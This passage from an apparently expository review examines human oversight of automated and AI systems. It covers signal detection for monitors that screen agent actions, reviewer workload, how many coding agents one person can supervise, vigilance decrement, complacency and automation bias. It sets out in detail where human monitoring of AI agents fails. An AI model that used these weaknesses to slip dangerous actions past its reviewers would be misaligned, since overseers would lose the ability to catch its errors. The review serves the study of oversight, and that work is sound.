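Langer and colleagues include unfair outputs among the errors, which makes the theory harder to apply. A scan either shows a bleed or doesn't, but whether a hiring tool is unfair depends on a standard someone has to choose. One standard might require the tool to recommend equal shares of men and women, and another equal shares of the qualified men and the qualified women. The same refusal could be a hit under one standard and a false alarm under the other. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers may need data on many decisions to monitor fairness between groups, so a person who sees one case at a time may have almost nothing to detect. Measurement in this area has barely begun, and *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) describes itself as a first step from conceptual uses of the theory towards empirical analysis.

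Some experimental evidence suggests that an AI system can shift people's criterion without changing their sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of sixteen words. One group worked without AI. Three groups received a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But all three groups that received recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than the group without AI, with criteria lower by 0.19 to 0.34. The group that explored without a recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as the group without AI, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for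 the group given only a recommendation.

Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", which seems too negative for this result. Participants' baseline criterion was about 1.16, well on the cautious side, so the recommendations moved them towards neutral. Whether that is worse depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and in a word puzzle neither does any. A more robust lesson from their work is that a study that reports only accuracy can miss a change in the kind of mistakes people make. They also found that participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but were no less prone to the shift. However, each participant judged only twenty puzzles, and the experts were not professionals.

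Readers who compare such studies should check what each one treats as the signal, because a d′ of 1 means something different in each. The signal is an error by the AI system in Langer and colleagues' study and a theme in the puzzle in Benk and Miller's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm, and it includes only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first.

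Signal detection theory also shows what a person can add to an automatic monitor. Douer and Meyer explain that someone aided by a reliable alarm should use two criteria, denying more readily when the alarm sounds and less readily when it is silent. Suppose that a monitor with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion screens the agent's actions, and that the reviewer looks only at the roughly 159 in every 1,000 that it flags. Dangerous actions are about five times as common among these as among all actions. If a miss still counts seventy times as much as a false alarm, the monitor and reviewer together catch about 58% of dangerous actions and stop about eleven harmless ones per 1,000, whereas the reviewer alone caught 37% and had to read every action. This gain assumes that the monitor and the reviewer make unrelated mistakes, and it shrinks if the same things fool both.

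Douer and Meyer focus on how much such a person contributes, which they measure as the uncertainty about her decision that remains once the system's output is known, divided by the total uncertainty about it. Someone who always follows the system scores 0, and someone whose decisions are unrelated to its output scores 1. In two laboratory experiments, the scores their model predicted correlated strongly with those they measured, except that people who were poor at the task relied too little on a system much better than they were. A reviewer who ignores the system and tosses a coin also scores 1, so a high score isn't a sign of good oversight. A score near 0 is more informative, since it means the decisions would have been almost the same without her.

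### Mental workload and its measures

These calculations keep d′ constant all afternoon, but the programmer's ability to spot a dangerous command probably depends on how much else she is doing. Mental workload depends on the person as well as the task, so the same sixty prompts may be light work for an experienced programmer at ten in the morning and heavy work for a tired beginner at six. Researchers cannot observe workload directly, so they estimate it in three main ways.

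The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. It asks people to rate a task on six scales:

- mental demand
- physical demand
- temporal demand, meaning time pressure
- their own performance
- effort
- frustration

In the original NASA Task Load Index, people rate their workload on six scales, then compare the scales in pairs and say which contributed more to their workload. There are fifteen pairs, so a scale chosen five times gets a third of the weight. Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the six ratings. The questionnaire is cheap and easy to use, but people usually fill it in after the task, and a single score can hide two minutes of high workload in an otherwise quiet hour.

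Another method is to add a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. If people respond more slowly or miss more tones, the main task is presumably leaving them less capacity. This measures workload during the task, but the extra task may disrupt what the researcher is trying to measure. Physiological signals don't require an extra task. Pupils tend to widen as mental effort rises, and heart rate tends to vary less from beat to beat. But light also affects pupil size and stress affects heart rate, so a change in either signal may not reflect mental effort.

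Christopher Wickens, an American psychologist, explained why the number of tasks is a poor guide to workload. In his multiple resource theory, people have several separate supplies of attention rather than one. Tasks interfere more when they use the same senses (sight or hearing), the same kind of material (words or spatial layouts) or the same stage of processing (perceiving and thinking, or responding). Within vision, he also distinguished focused from peripheral sight. Listening to the news while driving is easier than reading it because reading and driving both need the eyes. The programmer reads prompts while writing code, so both tasks need her eyes and her verbal thinking. Having the agent speak its requests would free her eyes, but she would still struggle to evaluate a command while writing.

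Measures of workload often disagree. Yei-Yu Yeh and Wickens argued in 1988 that ratings and performance can diverge for systematic reasons. Someone who tries harder may do better and also report a higher workload. Adding a second task raises people's ratings strongly even when the two tasks hardly interfere with each other. In 2015, Gerald Matthews and colleagues compared questionnaires with several physiological measures during simulated work with an unmanned ground vehicle. Many of the measures responded to changes in difficulty, but they correlated only weakly with one another. One measure is therefore a poor basis for concluding that an overseer's workload is acceptable. Errors on realistic cases matter more for safety than any of these measures, though errors may appear only after the person has run out of spare capacity.

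Too little work also causes problems. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite research in which situation awareness fell under high workload because tasks competed for attention, and under low workload because people became bored and complacent. Mark Young and Neville Stanton suggested in 2002, from experiments in a driving simulator, that attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little, which would leave a driver badly prepared for a sudden takeover. Joel Warm and colleagues argued in 2008, partly from NASA-TLX ratings, that watching for rare signals is hard and stressful mental work even when there is little to do, and this may contribute to the vigilance decrement. An employer who gives an overseer more screens to watch because she is sitting still could therefore be adding to an already high workload.

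### How many machines one person can supervise

Researchers who work on robots have a simple formula for how many of them one person can supervise. Fan-out, the number of machines, depends on neglect time (NT), the time a machine can run before its performance drops too far, and interaction time (IT), the time a person needs to put it right:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If a machine runs by itself for a time NT and then needs a person's attention for a time IT, the person can attend to NT / IT other machines while it runs, or NT / IT + 1 in total. A programmer whose coding agents each run for 20 minutes and then need 4 minutes of review could therefore handle 20/4 + 1 = 6, but she would be reviewing every minute of the day. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Four agents would keep her busy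 67% of the time and five would keep her busy 83%, so by this rule she should stop at four. Those studies did not involve people reading code, so the threshold is best treated as a rough warning.

Cummings and Mitchell argued that the formula also leaves out waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is dealing with another one, or because she has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed that it needs her. They add this waiting time (WT) to the interaction time:

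fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With 2 minutes of waiting, the programmer's figure falls to 20/6 + 1, or about 4.3, so she could supervise four agents. Cummings and Mitchell present even this as an upper limit on how many machines a person can control, not a prediction.

In a simulator test of this idea, each operator supervised four drones sent to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes, while operators watched their progress, changed plans when something unexpected happened and sometimes armed and fired the weapons by hand. Including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and most of the waiting came from lost situation awareness. Even with a highly automated design that needed the operator only for exceptions, predicted capacity fell by 36%. More automation shortened the queues, but operators still failed to notice some drones that needed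 attention. Operators always supervised four drones, so the capacities were calculated from measured times rather than observed by varying the number of drones.

In the earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell list, one person controlled between one and twelve aircraft, depending partly on how much each aircraft could do on its own. No single limit therefore applies to how many machines a person can supervise. An average can also obscure moments when three drones need help at once. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapts fan-out into a model that predicts failures as the work unfolds.

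Applying the formula to AI agents instead of drones raises another problem, because waiting does not always do harm. A drone that waits may miss its target or fly into danger. A coding agent that pauses until the programmer approves its work loses time but damages nothing, and she spends that time reviewing another agent, so counting it against her capacity is too pessimistic. If she is on the loop and the agent carries on until she objects, it can delete the folder before she reviews its work, and the formula does not measure how serious that would be.

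A more important mistake is to treat review time as fixed, because an agent that works three times as long will often produce three times as much to check. Suppose that better agents run for 60 minutes instead of 20. If a review still takes 4 minutes, fan-out rises from 6 to 16, and one programmer can supervise almost as many agents as three could before. If the review takes 12 minutes, fan-out is 60/12 + 1, so it stays at 6. If it takes 20 minutes because later changes build on earlier ones and the programmer has to reconstruct what happened, fan-out falls to 4. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a framework for supervising coding agents, lists maintaining an understanding of the agent's work among the demands that run through several stages of supervision, but a programmer with 16 agents would have little time for this.

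She could keep every review to 4 minutes however long the agent had been running. Her calculated fan-out would then be 16, but she would spend a third as long on each change, and her sensitivity would probably fall. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) put workshop participants under this kind of time pressure, giving them 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they concentrated on borderline cases or on the system's known weaknesses. The workshops did not measure how many grading errors each approach caught.

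Researchers have begun to ask programmers how many coding agents they can supervise at once. *ParallelPilot* (2026) records both the largest number of agents that developers ran together and the number they felt comfortable supervising. Comfort is useful to measure, but a programmer may feel comfortable while missing the dangerous action in each agent's work.

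## Laboratory experiments on monitoring automated systems

The reviewer in these calculations keeps the same sensitivity and criterion from her first case to her last. Psychologists have been testing since the 1940s whether real people stay this consistent. They have also tested what people notice when a usually reliable machine does most of the monitoring.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, and he built a laboratory version of their task. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes how participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face, one step every second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each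 skip. Some watched for one hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the military uses of this research, detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined slowly. If an observer goes from catching 85 signals in 100 to catching 75, misses rise by two-thirds. A break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. Another group received a telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder. Their detection then rose sharply, although waiting for the call had made them worse overall. Mackworth told another group to be on high alert while a simulated aircraft crossed a danger zone, but this had no effect.

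Many later experiments found the same decline, called the vigilance decrement. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. These figures are averages. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that the smooth average curve seldom fits any one person, so a rule that relieves every overseer after half an hour will relieve some too late and others unnecessarily.

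Researchers still disagree about why people report fewer signals over time. People may become less sensitive to the signals, require more evidence before responding (a stricter criterion), or stop looking for a while. In 1963, one team concluded that the criterion had shifted and another that sensitivity had fallen. A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues covered 138 conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in most of them. David Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that people in these experiments make hardly any false alarms, so a stricter criterion reduces hits but can hardly reduce false alarms. The statistics then wrongly show a loss of sensitivity.

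To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged animal. For one group, they included some animals without four legs as lures, which led to more false alarms. When the researchers analysed only responses to the targets and these lures, the criterion still became stricter over time but sensitivity no longer fell. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, accepts that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts but argues that dismissing them all is unwarranted. That seems right, since results from one word task cannot establish what happens when people monitor radar screens.

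The dispute bears on whether rest would help an overseer. In 1978, the psychologist Angus Craig reanalysed 30 studies and found that people expect too many signals at first and respond less often as they learn how rare signals are. An overseer who does this is adjusting her criterion to the base rate, as signal detection theory recommends, and a rest will not make her more suspicious. If she has instead stopped looking, a rest may be what she needs.

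### Too much work or too little

The two main explanations of the decrement have opposite implications for employers. According to overload theories, watching is demanding and drains a limited supply of attention faster than the person can restore it, while according to underload theories, watching is so dull that the mind wanders.

Experiments support both sides. Harder tasks often produce a steeper decline, and lack of sleep makes it worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes experiments in which performance declined more when the watching task also required people to hold locations or words in memory, as one would expect if memory is part of the limited supply. But in other studies, people did worse on an easy task than on two tasks at once, reported more wandering thoughts over time, and improved when the task became more varied.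 Studies of displays with many sources of signals have given contradictory results. One researcher found that performance declined from the first signal when people watched three displays. Others had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although participants missed many signals throughout.

Some researchers have tried to combine the theories. In one experiment cited by Hemmerich and colleagues, people's performance declined under low and high mental load but not under moderate load, though this result does not always replicate. In another account, a person's mental resources stay constant, but she gradually loses the control needed to keep them on the task. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover every case. An employer can most safely infer that breaks help under either theory, whereas a second task could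 help or harm a bored overseer, depending on how demanding it is.

Peter Hancock, a human factors researcher, has suggested that the decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where volunteers must keep watching for signals that don't matter to them. Hemmerich and colleagues answer that drivers of automated cars and people doing military surveillance show similar declines. They also mention a study of mammogram reading, a high-stakes task, in which readers' sensitivity did not fall over time.

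It also applies to some kinds of oversight better than others. The pointer's skip was over in a second, as a brief warning on a robot fleet's dashboard might be. A permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it, so the programmer won't miss it by looking away, but she may look at it and fail to see what is wrong with it.

### Rare targets

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among overlapping pictures of everyday objects, a simplified version of luggage screening. Each display stayed up until the person answered. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. The pictures were no harder when tools were rare, but people had learned that the answer was nearly always "no" and gave it more readily and sooner.

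Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of these misses were slips of the finger. When they let people correct their previous answer, most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe's group replied in 2009 with a study that used more realistic images of luggage, and people still missed many rare targets even though they could correct themselves. Both results can be true. A ten-second delay between "allow" and the deletion would help a programmer who realises at once what she has pressed, but not one who never noticed the folder's name.

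Professionals also miss more targets when the targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. This is unusually strong evidence, because the researchers knew the right answers and the readers were doing their real jobs. It is consistent with the mammogram study in which performance held steady over time, since readers can miss rare cancers at the same rate all day.

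### Complacency

In Mackworth's and Wolfe's experiments, people did all the detecting. Raja Parasuraman and his co-workers studied what happens when a machine does most of it. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues tested 24 adults aged 19 to 43 on a simple flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks. An automatic system monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions, which occurred 16 times every ten minutes. If the system missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key.

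For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant, and it caught either 14 of the 16 malfunctions every time or 9 of the 16 every time. For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. After 40 minutes, the group with changing reliability was catching more than 80% of the malfunctions that the automation missed. The group with constant reliability averaged about a third, according to later summaries of the research. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

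It made no significant difference whether the constant automation was good or mediocre. Parasuraman and his co-workers suggested that people form a fixed view of a machine that always behaves the same way, and then stop examining it. Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo later did find that people monitored more reliable automation less well, over a range of reliability much closer to perfect. The full publication, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), covers two experiments with 40 people in total. It also reports that when the gauges were the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whatever the automation's reliability. So people can monitor an automated system well for the length of such a session, but they stop doing it well when other work requires their attention, as the programmer's code does.

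Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because someone who divides her attention perfectly among three tasks will sometimes be looking at the fuel tanks when a gauge drifts. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often a participant should look at the gauges and then show that she looked less often. The instructions in the 1992 experiment strengthen this objection. The experimenters asked participants to supervise the automation but told them to focus on tracking and fuel, so participants neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. But both groups received the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain why one group caught more than twice as many failures as the other.

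The objection also matters for AI. An employer who tells programmers to work quickly and to check every prompt is giving them much the same instructions, and they are likely to put speed ahead of checking.

### Omissions and commissions

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In an error of commission, the person follows the machine's wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both with 80 students in a simulated flight task. Half had an automated aid that monitored the gauges and gave instructions, and the other half had only the gauges. The experimenters told everyone that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

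When the aid failed to report an event, students who had the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The first result is more informative because it includes a comparison with unaided students. The second has no such baseline, since only the aided group received wrong instructions. Whether the aid was harmful overall also depends on how many mistakes it prevented when it was right.

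Professional pilots made the same errors in a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. An automated message falsely reported an engine fire, and all the pilots who received it shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots said they would not shut down an engine because of such a message alone. Some also remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared. Overseers may therefore be sincere but wrong when an organisation asks them how they would respond to bad advice.

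Complacency and automation bias overlap, and people often use the terms interchangeably. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and distinguished them by the situation in which they arise. Complacency appears as too little checking when someone monitors automation while doing other tasks. Automation bias appears when someone makes a wrong decision with the help of an aid. They argue that attention plays a central part in both. A person may never look at the gauge that would reveal the error, or may look at it without taking in what it shows. In the second case, a software record of where she looked would wrongly suggest that she had checked.

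Their review is pessimistic about whether training or expertise removes these problems. Experts as well as novices show both, practice alone does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias. Training and expertise can still help, though. In one experiment, pilots with a few hundred flying hours detected more automation failures than people who had never flown, even though both groups became complacent. In work by Manzey's group, people who had met actual failures during training later checked an automated aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it could fail, but some still followed a wrong diagnosis. Skitka and colleagues also found that students made fewer errors when they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or accuracy. Having a second person in the cockpit did not reduce the errors.

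### Taking over after a failure

A person who notices that an automated system has failed must then do the task themselves. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this second step in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey. Some worked alone, and others worked with an expert system (a program that applies stored rules) at one of several levels of automation, from giving recommendations to deciding everything by itself. Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

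People who had been working with full automation took longer to decide just after the automation failed than people who had worked manually throughout. They also had poorer situation awareness, particularly in understanding what the information meant, though they had perceived the facts well enough. Intermediate levels of automation, which kept the person involved in deciding, did less harm. The experiment separates the out-of-the-loop problem from deskilling, because nobody loses a skill in one session. However, the failure made it obvious to participants that they had to take over, which a real overseer may have to discover for herself.

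According to a review of automated driving cited by Saghafian and colleagues, people often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take control. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 750 metres in that time.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The degree rises when a machine does more within one stage of a task or takes over a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. At higher degrees, people and machines together performed routine work better, and people's workload tended to fall. But performance was worse when the automation failed, and situation awareness was generally poorer. Both problems increased most clearly once the automation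 moved from analysing information to selecting actions. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

The meta-analysis shows the direction of the trade-off, but it does not establish that less automation is safer. A designer also needs the failure rate and the losses from failure to weigh the gains against the risks. Suppose that a higher degree of automation saves two minutes on each of 1,000 tasks and adds an hour to the repair of one failure. The employer gains more than 32 hours. But if that failure destroys a customer's data, perhaps no amount of saved time would make up for it.

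Some experiments do not fit this pattern. Bernd Lorenz and colleagues reported in 2002 that in a simulated spacecraft, people with the most automated help in diagnosing faults did not cope worst when that help failed, apparently because they had used their free time to keep track of the system. Automation that frees attention may therefore improve supervision if the person uses that attention to supervise, but the programmer in this position would more likely use it to work on her own code.

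Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) presented the strongest challenge in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They tested licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. They argued that results from simple laboratory tasks may not extend to complex work, where trained operators have procedures, many sources of information and long experience of the plant. Wickens, Onnasch and their co-authors replied the same year, accepting that the experiment found no effect of the degree of automation but arguing that it was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect.

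The reply has some merit, because one experiment that finds no difference is weak evidence against 18 that find one on average, especially when few licensed operators are available to take part. But it doesn't address the main worry, which is that the effect may appear only under particular conditions. A designer would then need to know whether her workplace meets them, and the meta-analysis drew mostly on simpler settings. The laboratory studies are probably the closer match for a single programmer supervising an agent while doing something else, but the control-room result deserves more weight for a trained crew running a plant with AI assistance.

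### Eyes on the road

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment at Volvo Cars in which 76 drivers supervised a partly automated car on a test track. The car steered and kept its speed almost flawlessly for about half an hour. Then the car ahead moved aside and revealed either a stationary car or a large bag in the lane. The automation did not respond to the obstacle, and almost 30% of the drivers let the car hit it.

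In an experiment by Victor and colleagues, 21 drivers (28%) crashed an automated car into an object they were looking at. The experimenters had explained the system's limits and told drivers that they were responsible for supervising it. The car also reminded inattentive drivers to watch the road, which worked, and some drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers who crashed expected the car to deal with the object, and that supervision depends on understanding the need to act as well as on looking.

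This result counts heavily against safeguards that measure only whether a person is present and attentive. Eye tracking could confirm that the programmer read the sixtieth prompt, but she might still assume that the agent knew what the folder held because it had been right fifty-nine times. The experiment had no group that drove manually towards the same objects, so the 28% does not precisely measure the effect of automation. Still, it seems very unlikely that a quarter of alert drivers would steer an ordinary car into a stationary one in daylight.

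### From the laboratory to AI systems

Many of the volunteers in these experiments were students or other newcomers to the task, but inexperience does not fully explain their errors, because professionals make them too. Radiologists missed rare cancers, and pilots shut down a healthy engine. The students' results are therefore a reasonable guide to which errors an overseer is likely to make, but not to how many.

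Short sessions are a more serious limitation. The 1992 participants used their automation for a total of two hours over four sessions. That is long enough for attention to move elsewhere, but too short to show the effects of months of use. An experienced user might learn which of her agent's functions fail and check those, or she might stop checking. Two-hour experiments cannot show which would happen, and they cannot test Bainbridge's claim that skills fade.

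Failure rates in the laboratory are also far too high. Even the better of the two constant systems in the 1992 experiment missed two malfunctions every ten minutes. If one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous and the programmer answers 60 prompts a day, she will see a dangerous one about every 17 working days. Wolfe's results suggest that people miss more targets as targets become rarer, so a detection rate measured with frequent failures is probably too optimistic for her, although higher stakes might make her miss fewer. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving each person one unexpected failure, as at Volvo, but then each person supplies only one yes-or-no result. With 76 drivers, the true crash rate under the same conditions could plausibly be between 19% and 39%.

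Finally, anyone who looked could see the problems in these experiments, such as the drifted pointer or the bag in the road, but an AI system's error may look correct even to a careful expert. The experiments mainly test whether people check and act on what they see, so they may underestimate failures of oversight where checking is difficult. They give designers good reason to expect less checking when a system is steadily reliable and its overseer has other work to do. They don't establish how many prompts per day are safe or what share of an agent's errors a reviewer will catch, so a company has to measure these with its own reviewers and system.

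## Experiments on decisions made with AI advice

A person who receives AI advice has to judge whether it is right. Researchers usually study this by giving people a series of cases, such as hotel reviews that may be fake. Participants see the AI's advice on each case and then make the final decision. The researchers, who know the right answers, compare the accuracy of people using AI advice with that of people alone and the AI alone.

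### Beating both the person and the AI

A team shows complementary performance if it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Suppose a radiologist alone reads 80 of 100 head scans correctly and an AI tool alone reads 90 correctly. When she sees the tool's advice, she accepts 85 of its 90 correct readings, wrongly overrules the other five, and corrects two of its ten wrong readings. Together they get 87 scans right, seven more than she did alone but three fewer than the tool did alone. The team therefore lacks complementary performance, although a study that compared it only with the radiologist would report a success.

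To beat the tool, she must correct more of its errors than she introduces. In principle, she could do much better than the tool. If her errors and the tool's are unrelated, both are wrong on only about two scans in 100, so someone who always knew which to believe would get about 98 right.

The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for a person to improve on its accuracy by reviewing its advice. When the tool is right 90% of the time, a radiologist who overrules 5% of its correct readings must correct 45% of its wrong ones to match the accuracy of the tool alone. When it is right 99% of the time, a radiologist who overrules 1% of its correct readings must correct 99% of its wrong ones.

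However, she could lower the overall accuracy and still make the hospital safer, if the five readings she spoils lead to unnecessary second scans and the two she corrects had missed bleeds that would have killed someone. Gaube and colleagues list three ways oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and performing better together than either does alone. An overseer may therefore be worth having even if the team doesn't achieve the third. Her employer would still need evidence that her corrections prevent more harm than her mistakes cause, and most experiments do not measure harm.

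### What the syntheses found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person, the AI and the team. Two years later, the same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI. For Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents searched the literature, selected the papers and extracted the numbers. Both syntheses express differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations:

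| | 2024 synthesis | 2026 synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of person and AI | −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (95% interval −0.52 to −0.18) |

On average, AI advice helped people, but the human-AI team did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The studies hardly overlap, so the second result is not just a reanalysis of the same data. Comparing teams with the higher of two measured scores is slightly unfair to them, because luck partly determines which score is higher. Results varied greatly between experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular hospital or office.

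In the 2024 synthesis, teams choosing between fixed options fell short of their better member by 0.27, while teams creating something, such as a text or an image, outperformed their better member by 0.19. The second figure could be due to chance because it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Approving an action or confirming a diagnosis is a choice between fixed options, so oversight mostly involves the kind of task on which teams did worse.

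The team's performance also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the team beat both by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the team fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%.

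Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement. It probably also matters that a person working with a more accurate AI has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to change by mistake. Both explanations imply that an organisation should separately measure the performance of its reviewers and its AI before assuming that adding a reviewer will improve decisions. It should repeat the measurement after each major upgrade of the AI.

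Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 synthesis come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so more than nine in ten cannot be used to tell whether the person added anything. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each step of the automated process, and acknowledge that their agents may have missed studies or misread statistics. They included only peer-reviewed work, which tends to lag behind the newest models.

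One of its exploratory findings is that teams did better, even compared with their better member, when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This deserves a proper test. Only three experiments in the earlier synthesis had divided the task this way. The finding is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways, but it is consistent with the arithmetic, because a person who decides only the cases or sub-tasks she is better at has fewer chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

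### Explanations and stated uncertainty

People who cannot tell good AI advice from bad might be helped if the AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Crowdworkers judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the advice and the AI's confidence in it, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI most.

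Teams sometimes outperformed both the person and the AI working alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues pointed out that in earlier studies where explanations seemed to help, the AI was much more accurate than the participants. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they judge its advice no better than before.

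The same reasoning may explain an apparent conflict between the two syntheses. The 2024 synthesis found no significant effect of explanations, while the 2026 synthesis associates them with larger gains, but only in comparison with people working alone. We would expect this pattern if explanations simply persuaded people to follow an AI that is usually right. That would not help an overseer, whose job is to catch the cases where the AI is wrong.

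An explanation can help people reject wrong AI advice if it makes the advice easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues showed this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), in which people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong answer easy to spot, people followed wrong advice less often. When checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze, the explanation made little difference. Larger rewards for accuracy also reduced overreliance. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld similarly concluded from a literature review that explanations help people outperform an AI only to the extent that they let people verify its answer.

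"These files look temporary" is therefore a poor explanation for the programmer on her sixtieth permission prompt, because it gives her nothing to check. A list of the programs that opened the folder this week would be better, because she could quickly see that one of them is the customer database. Many tasks have no such quick check. A radiologist can look again at a spot that an AI tool has marked, but the mark doesn't help her find a bleed that the tool missed.

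Another remedy is to show people how confident the AI is. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), asked people to predict from census data whether someone had a high income. People who saw the AI's confidence relied on the AI more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. But people and the AI together did not become more accurate, apparently because people had little to contribute on the cases where the AI was unsure. Showing the AI's confidence helps people decide when to use their own judgement, but this is useful only if their judgement is good on those cases.

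How an AI words its uncertainty matters too, at least for chatbots. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with an AI's help. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less and gave more correct answers. An impersonal version, such as "it's not clear", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Expressing uncertainty does not help with errors that the AI makes confidently. If an agent is wrongly certain that the customer's folder is temporary, accurately reporting its confidence will make the programmer less careful.

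### Making people think first

Explanations and confidence scores work only if people think about them. Cognitive forcing changes the decision procedure and is meant to ensure that they do. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates while keeping a similar flavour. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Some had to wait for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they asked.

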